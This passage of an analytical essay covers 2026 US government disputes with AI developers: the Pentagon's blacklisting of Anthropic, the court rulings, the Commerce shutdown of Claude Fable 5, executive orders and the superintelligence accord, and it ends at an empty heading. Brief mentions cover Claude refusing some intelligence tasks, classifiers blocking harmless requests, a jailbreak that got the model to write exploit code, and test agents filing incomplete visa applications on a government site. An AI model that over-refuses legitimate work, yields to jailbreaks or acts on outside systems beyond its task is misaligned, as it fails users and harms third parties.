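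In 2017 the new system had only 40 targets but still produced more than 500 million records, including duplicates. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the new law, because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The oversight board found that the system had cost about $100 million and had given the FBI new information only twice.

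## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic publicly refused a demand from the Department of War. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every military contractor. No other AI company has so openly used the kind of veto that Bostrom wants companies to have. The largest telephone companies, by contrast, helped the NSA in secret, and their customers found out years later.

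The fullest account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She quotes the emails, contract terms and official memos, and the government did not dispute most of the facts.

### Claude on classified systems

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through other contractors' platforms. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million over two years.

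Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. The military terms allowed officials to use its AI to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no human involved.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It could not see what officials typed into Claude, and it could not change a model or shut it down once the model was running on the department's systems.

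Claude's training separately limited its use, because a model can refuse a task that the contract allows. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that sides with the government. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a version for national security work, partly to handle such material.

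### The demand for all lawful uses

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to add a similar clause to all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

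Amodei defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can already buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine them into profiles of millions of people.

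Two incidents made the department more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The court papers do not name the operation, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

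Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

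### The measures against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell computing to both the Pentagon and Anthropic.

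On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Officials normally use this label to keep out products that a foreign enemy might have tampered with. The justification was a four-page memo that Michael finished on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The department's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who was not negotiating with the company.

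Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim because Anthropic had no such access, and argued instead that the company might secretly sabotage a future version. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. He is unlikely to have written that to a company he expected to sabotage American weapons.

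Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic little, since even its full value was about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But the wider ban alarmed more than 100 business customers, who contacted Anthropic, and the company estimated that the ban could cost it several billion dollars that year.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the deal also protected its own limits, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances.

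The contract language that OpenAI published was weaker than a flat ban, because it barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Department policy restricts such weapons but does not forbid them. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules in force at the time, so the department could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy.

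Critics also pointed out that the surveillance clause relied on existing law, the weakness Amodei had complained about. Within days OpenAI and the department added a sentence against intentional surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with commercially bought data. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
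|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control |

After the amendment, the two companies' terms on surveillance were fairly close, and most of the remaining difference was about weapons. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but he was right that a promise to follow existing rules adds little to them.

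### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because Congress had assigned challenges under the two laws to different places.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
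| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

Judge Lin held that Congress had aimed the first law at hidden sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on all commercial activity. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

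The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design, whatever the company's motive. The majority also thought the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused the department's contract terms, not because of its public statements. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

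Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Katsas's reading fits the words "any person", but it covers almost every frontier model, because all the main developers train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's safety systems would qualify too. Whether a company is a supply-chain risk would then depend mostly on whether the department objects to its restrictions. Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It said the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

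On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no question of broad legal importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive. For now, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to contractors' unrelated businesses.

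### The case against a supplier's veto

Shortly after announcing OpenAI's deal, Altman wrote on X that he was surprised by how much people disagreed about whether an elected government or unelected private companies should have more power. He preferred the government. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change what the military may do, but citizens who dislike Anthropic's rules cannot vote against them. A supplier's veto could also serve causes that Anthropic's admirers would oppose. For example, a company with large sales in China could forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan.

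The military argument is about reliability. An officer who had to call Anthropic for an exception during a missile attack would be better off with a less capable model that always worked. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

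According to WFMD, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. If that is true, Anthropic's limits on these two uses would not prevent anything the department planned. They would mainly let the company argue about where mass surveillance begins, which officials and judges can decide under existing law.

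### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic never claimed a right to keep the contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The democratic argument is a good reason for a government to leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it does not explain why the supplier's other customers should have to leave too. Even OpenAI, which gained from the dispute, opposed the designation.

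The department's position also relies heavily on the word "lawful". Executive branch lawyers decide what is lawful until a court disagrees. After 2001, the telephone companies relied on the government's assurance that what it asked of them was lawful, but that assurance was based on a faulty memo. A company that agrees to all lawful uses therefore accepts the government's view of its powers, perhaps for years. When the government punishes companies that refuse, it is giving them orders rather than working with them as partners.

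MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October court filing by seventeen former officials who had served in Republican and Democratic administrations. They warned that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted. They also thought the ruling would let future administrations punish any company that fell out of favor.

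The government had a strong case for changing suppliers, especially if it really faced phone calls in the middle of an operation. The punishment was poorly justified because it went far beyond the military systems that the reliability argument covers.

### What the refusal changed

Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic's refusal prevented any use of AI. The department had another supplier within hours, and xAI had reportedly already accepted its terms. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Joint consent requires the government to need Anthropic's agreement in particular, but here it needed only one willing company out of several.

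The refusal had more effect as publicity. It turned an obscure contract clause into a national argument, which probably contributed a good deal to OpenAI's amendment on surveillance. The public learned what the Pentagon was asking for, and what OpenAI had accepted, while both could still be changed.

Anthropic could also risk refusing because its models were unusually good. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the NSA began using it. Yet on November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Lin had found that Anthropic insisted on only two limits, so Michael was either describing older terms or exaggerating.

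### Competition between suppliers

The dispute encouraged companies to compete by offering the military fewer restrictions. Punishment adds to that pressure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two equally good suppliers each decide whether to accept the Pentagon's terms. The contract is worth 1, and they split it if both accept or both refuse. Keeping the restrictions is worth another 3 to each company, but the restrictions survive only if both refuse and the Pentagon gives in.

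| | Other company refuses | Other company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| This company refuses | 3.5 | 0, or −5 with punishment |
| This company accepts | 1 | 0.5 |

Without punishment, refusing is worthwhile for a company if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 percent likely to refuse too. If the government makes a lone refuser lose 5, that threshold rises to about 69 percent. Punishing the first company to refuse therefore discourages the others. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. A joint commitment like the vaccine makers' pledge would help. OpenAI took a small step in that direction when it asked the department to offer its terms to every developer. Some employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic.

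So far this has been a race over contract terms, and there is no evidence that any company cut safety testing or weakened its models' training to please the Pentagon. But if the appeals court's ruling stands, training a model to refuse tasks becomes a commercial risk for any company that sells to the military. The Mythos talks suggest the dispute could also feed a race in another way. A company has more freedom to refuse when the government cannot easily replace its model, so a developer that wants to keep its principles has a reason to stay ahead.

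### The check on abuse

Anthropic's refusal did little by itself to prevent power concentration, but the company's survival may matter. A court blocked the broadest measures within a month, and Anthropic's share sale went ahead in November. Other companies have seen that a rich developer can refuse the Pentagon and stay in business, but also that refusing can lead to months of litigation and the loss of all military work, which a smaller company might not survive.

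The legal protection that Anthropic won in California also depended partly on its having spoken out, because Lin's finding of retaliation rests on Amodei's public criticism. A company that refused quietly would have a weaker First Amendment claim, though it could still argue that the department had misused the supply-chain law. A company asked to assist a secret program, as the telephone companies were in 2001, might be unable to speak publicly, and the most serious abuses of AI would probably be secret too.

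## Government influence over model releases in 2026

While the Pentagon fought Anthropic over what officials could do with Claude, other parts of the US government gained a say in when companies released their models and to whom. Congress passed no licensing law. Officials relied on voluntary agreements, an executive order, and an export-control letter that took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days.

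### Mythos and its selected users

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. It said that Claude Mythos Preview outperformed people at some hacking tasks, and through a program called Project Glasswing it limited the model to selected organizations that could use it to find and fix flaws in critical software. No official ordered this, so Anthropic still held the right to release the model, though it also offered to help the government defend against such models.

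By early June, reports suggested that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review presumes that the NSA was preparing offensive operations, though the agency is also responsible for protecting the government's own networks. If that is correct, an intelligence agency was preparing attacks with a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Restricting a model to trusted users therefore does not ensure that it is used only for defense.

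### Testing by agreement

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to have their models evaluated by CAISI, the government's testing body within the Commerce Department, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. The department published a page announcing the new agreements but took it down shortly afterwards. The Cairo Review attributes the removal to disagreement over how to handle models like Mythos without a clear legal framework.

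Companies have a practical reason to take part. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists resources that only the federal government has, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense. If a weapon design is secret, a company's staff may not recognize that a model has revealed part of it. CAISI can only advise, which is its weakness.

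### The June executive order

President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). He had pulled an earlier version in late May over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models early.

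| Step | Who decides | How open it is |
|---|---|---|
| Design the tests | Several agencies, including the NSA | Classified |
| Ask for an assessment | The developer, voluntarily | The order requires no announcement |
| Designate a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Developers see assessments "as appropriate" |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer, voluntarily | Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules |
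| Choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next | The developer and the government together | The order requires no public list |

The 30 days come before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, not before its public release. A company that follows every step would therefore give access first to the government, then to selected organizations and finally to the public, with no limit on how long the partners' stage may take. The order covers only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous because it could help design a biological virus would not qualify.

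The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) identifies several problems for developers. Officials have no deadline for responding, and companies cannot sue to enforce the order. A company that disagrees with its designation also has little recourse, because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but notes how extensive a system it sets up. Once the NSA has tests, staff and a review window in place, a later president could make the process compulsory much more easily.

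Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department demanded a license under a different law.

### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for general use. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that could help an attacker. Anthropic set them so strictly that they also blocked many harmless requests, and users complained. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours in total helping to test these safeguards.

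Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models without a license. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a later Bloomberg report that the directive had threatened criminal charges.

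Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, gave a broader reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. He did not explain what they might use them for.

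Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Claude for its own cloud customers, found the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that they prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business took the matter to senior officials. The Cairo Review infers that cloud providers could become a third party in release decisions, alongside developers and governments. Amazon's researchers found a way around safeguards that government and private testers had examined for weeks, which supports letting many outsiders examine a model. But a cloud company also has commercial interests, and Amazon's warning helped to shut down a supplier's product within days.

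The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, taking Fable offline denied attackers almost nothing. But this evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, and its June 12 statement had described only minor, already known flaws without mentioning the exploit code. The government has not published anything that contradicts Anthropic's findings. The Cairo Review considers it possible that officials had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos but doubts that this was their main reason for acting.

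Anthropic's strongest argument was that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the standard of recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everybody. If, for illustration, there were a 20 percent chance each week that somebody would find a narrow jailbreak in any given model, only about 7 percent of models would last 12 weeks without a recall.

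Officials would need a way to distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four criteria, and is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic drafted the scale after officials shut down its model, so a regulator should not simply adopt it. Still, a published scale would be better than a phone call about secret evidence.

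### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, can privately tell one company that it needs a license. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

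The letter went well beyond the first ground, because the rule names particular countries and the letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world. A more basic question is whether letting people use a model counts as an export. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS advice to companies from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not have it.

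The government could respond that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because foreign companies can distill the model from its answers. Anthropic has itself complained about such distillation. But export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. Harvard Law Review questions why distillation should count when sharing a finished program does not. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it helps somebody build a controlled item. The letter did not rely on that theory, because it restricted the models and not particular answers.

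Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the Commerce Department's legal theory for taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people remains untested, and BIS could try the same approach against another company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026), though other agencies may have been involved informally.

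### How access came back

The department eased the controls in stages. On June 26, a second letter allowed listed organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable became available again the next day.

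Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks ordinary coding and debugging more often. CyberScoop expects this to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security work, although the classifier is meant to protect networks.

Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside official testers, supply computing power for government research, and warn promptly of significant jailbreaks.

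A government that can shut down a company's main product can use that power to win concessions, and this may have happened with Anthropic. The company's promises had some precedent, because it had worked with government testers for nearly two years and said it wanted to expand the work. It also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. But it made the promises while the government was deciding whether customers could have its newest models, so it is unclear how voluntary they were.

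On June 26, another developer announced that it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. It called this a short-term step. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and regular consultation about major launches. Developers can still legally refuse, but after June they would have to consider what had happened to Fable.

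On August 4, three days after the deadline in Trump's order, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how the voluntary framework would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. There is some justification for keeping the tests secret, since publishing them would show attackers which abilities the government fears most. It is harder to justify secret rules about who submits a model, when, and what happens next.

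### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems.
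2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

These commitments apply during training, so they cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But they give the government no say over a release. There is also no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires disclosing the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

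The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility that the government will eventually turn the commitments into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Officials met the companies again in early December. The year-end deadline for internal teams and outside auditors still stood, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), and the board committees were due to meet by January 31, 2027 to assess compliance, so until then there is little to judge except the text.

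### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He has ordered agencies to call all AI "super intelligence," so the title doesn't limit the group to systems smarter than people. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The three vice chairs named in its charter are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified blacklisting it.

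Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth among the members, and former Trump AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. It reports that the charter covers risks to banking, energy, transportation, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biological threats. The group must also consider civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the harm that excessive regulation could do.

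The group has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due on February 1, 2027, if the period began with the announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group began work in mid-October. If the period began then, the report would be due about two weeks later.

One question in the charter is whether the law should require developers to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government. Clayton seemed to favor something like this in October, when MeriTalk (2026) quoted him as saying that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations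 repair their systems.

Clayton's group can recommend rules but not make them. At a November 12 meeting, members discussed national standards for reporting incidents and ways to encourage banks, power companies and other critical businesses to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire in December.

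The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will coordinate prosecutions involving AI, advise on new laws, and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its founding memo emphasizes misuse by foreign states and criminals and favors proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation".

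### Early warning and early access

The strongest argument for these arrangements is that they can help protect against misuse. If officials and the operators of power grids and hospitals get a model before criminals do, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Trump's order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. A few weeks' lead helps if operators can install the fixes in that time, which rural hospitals may struggle to do.

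Restricting access to a model protects only against people who do not have it. It does not prevent theft, and the advantage ends for everyone if a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Axios reported that American allies lost part of their ability to defend their networks when Anthropic's models went offline in June.

The risk of power concentration comes from one agency holding several roles. Under the June order, the NSA helps design the tests, its director decides which models count as dangerous, and the agency sees them early. If the reports about Mythos are true, it also uses such models against foreign networks. An agency that finds an unusually good hacking model has a reason to want it kept from the public, and sometimes a reason to leave a flaw unrepaired so that it can exploit it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict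 of interest.

The government also gains influence by helping to choose trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful model months before its competitors has a real advantage. Officials could favor their friends when choosing, though no public evidence suggests that they have.

The executive branch also writes many of the rules for its own use of AI. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. OpenAI's contract depends partly on that directive, though the company says the version in force when the contract was signed applies.

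Secrecy makes such conflicts harder to detect. The Fable order ended in less than three weeks, partly because Anthropic could announce it the same evening and a great many customers noticed. If the government had objected during a confidential 30-day review, the public might never have learned that the model existed. Reviewing models before release disrupts customers less and probably prevents misuse better, but it removes the publicity that made the Fable decision easy to question. Trump's order does not require officials to report to Congress on the models they examine, although Congress could ask.

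As of December, it is plausible but unproven that government influence over model releases has reduced misuse. The government has not published a case in which early access prevented an attack, and the one time it is known to have forced a model off the market, the public evidence suggests that it overreacted. There is also no public evidence that the government has abused its influence. But officials now know much more about new models than legislators, courts or voters do, and the telephone surveillance program began with a similar imbalance.

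### Too weak and too strong

Critics who want stronger rules say that everything important is voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that Clayton's group lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Advocates of mandatory testing make the same complaint about the June order, since a developer with something to hide can decline to participate.

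Other critics think the government already has too much power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the Fable order worried developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS can regulate remote use, any company that sells AI over the cloud could receive a similar letter. The Cairo Review adds that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may turn to openly published models, particularly Chinese ones, because Washington cannot shut them down.

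Both complaints can be true, since careless developers can avoid the voluntary tests and even a careful developer can lose its product overnight without seeing the evidence. A law could address both problems by making tests compulsory above a defined threshold, requiring written reasons for any block, and allowing a quick appeal. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the day it lost Fable. Anthropic and other large companies would benefit from predictable rules, since they can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Congress should consider this advantage when setting the threshold, though it isn't a reason to reject the idea.

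### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won the November midterm elections by a wide margin. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, counts at least 250 Democratic seats out of 435 in the new House and 56 out of 100 in the Senate.

A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable, because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action on AI. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so it would need the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Trump opposes binding rules, so a general licensing law is unlikely unless he changes his mind or another alarming incident persuades enough Republicans to override him.

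Narrower measures are more likely to pass. Wiblin expects strong bipartisan support for requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft, and sees signs of support for whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and kill switches. Congress could also attach money for CAISI to a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. CAISI still couldn't block a release, but better funding would let this civilian agency do more of the testing that the June order gives to the NSA.

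Congressional committees can also question people under oath without the president's agreement. Wiblin suggests questions only for the companies, such as which models they are training and whether they have left embarrassing safety results unpublished. Committees could just as usefully ask officials which models they have examined, who chose the trusted partners, and what evidence Lutnick had on June 12.

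## Government shares in AI companies

The US government gained its influence over model releases in 2026 without owning any part of a frontier developer. Some politicians and at least one developer wanted the public to have a stake in these companies. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, announced a bill that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

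An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote on how the company is run. A government can also acquire a financial stake without votes, or the power to block decisions without a financial stake. The Trump administration has done both with industrial companies.

### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later he announced that the chipmaker would give the government a stake of about 10 percent, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government paid the $8.9 billion price with federal funding that Intel had already won but not yet received. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with no board seat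 and no governance or information rights.

The government's stake in Intel has gained roughly $32 billion on paper. It was worth $36 billion in April, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. It later reached $61 billion before a selloff cut it to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The shares give the government no right to see Intel's plans. Trump clearly had influence over Intel, but he had it before the government owned any shares.

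By contrast, the government's golden share in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain company decisions but brings in little or no income. The government received the share when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. According to Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute, the administration has already used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The workers there presumably welcomed the decision, but the company had to pay to keep the plant open.

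### OpenAI's offer

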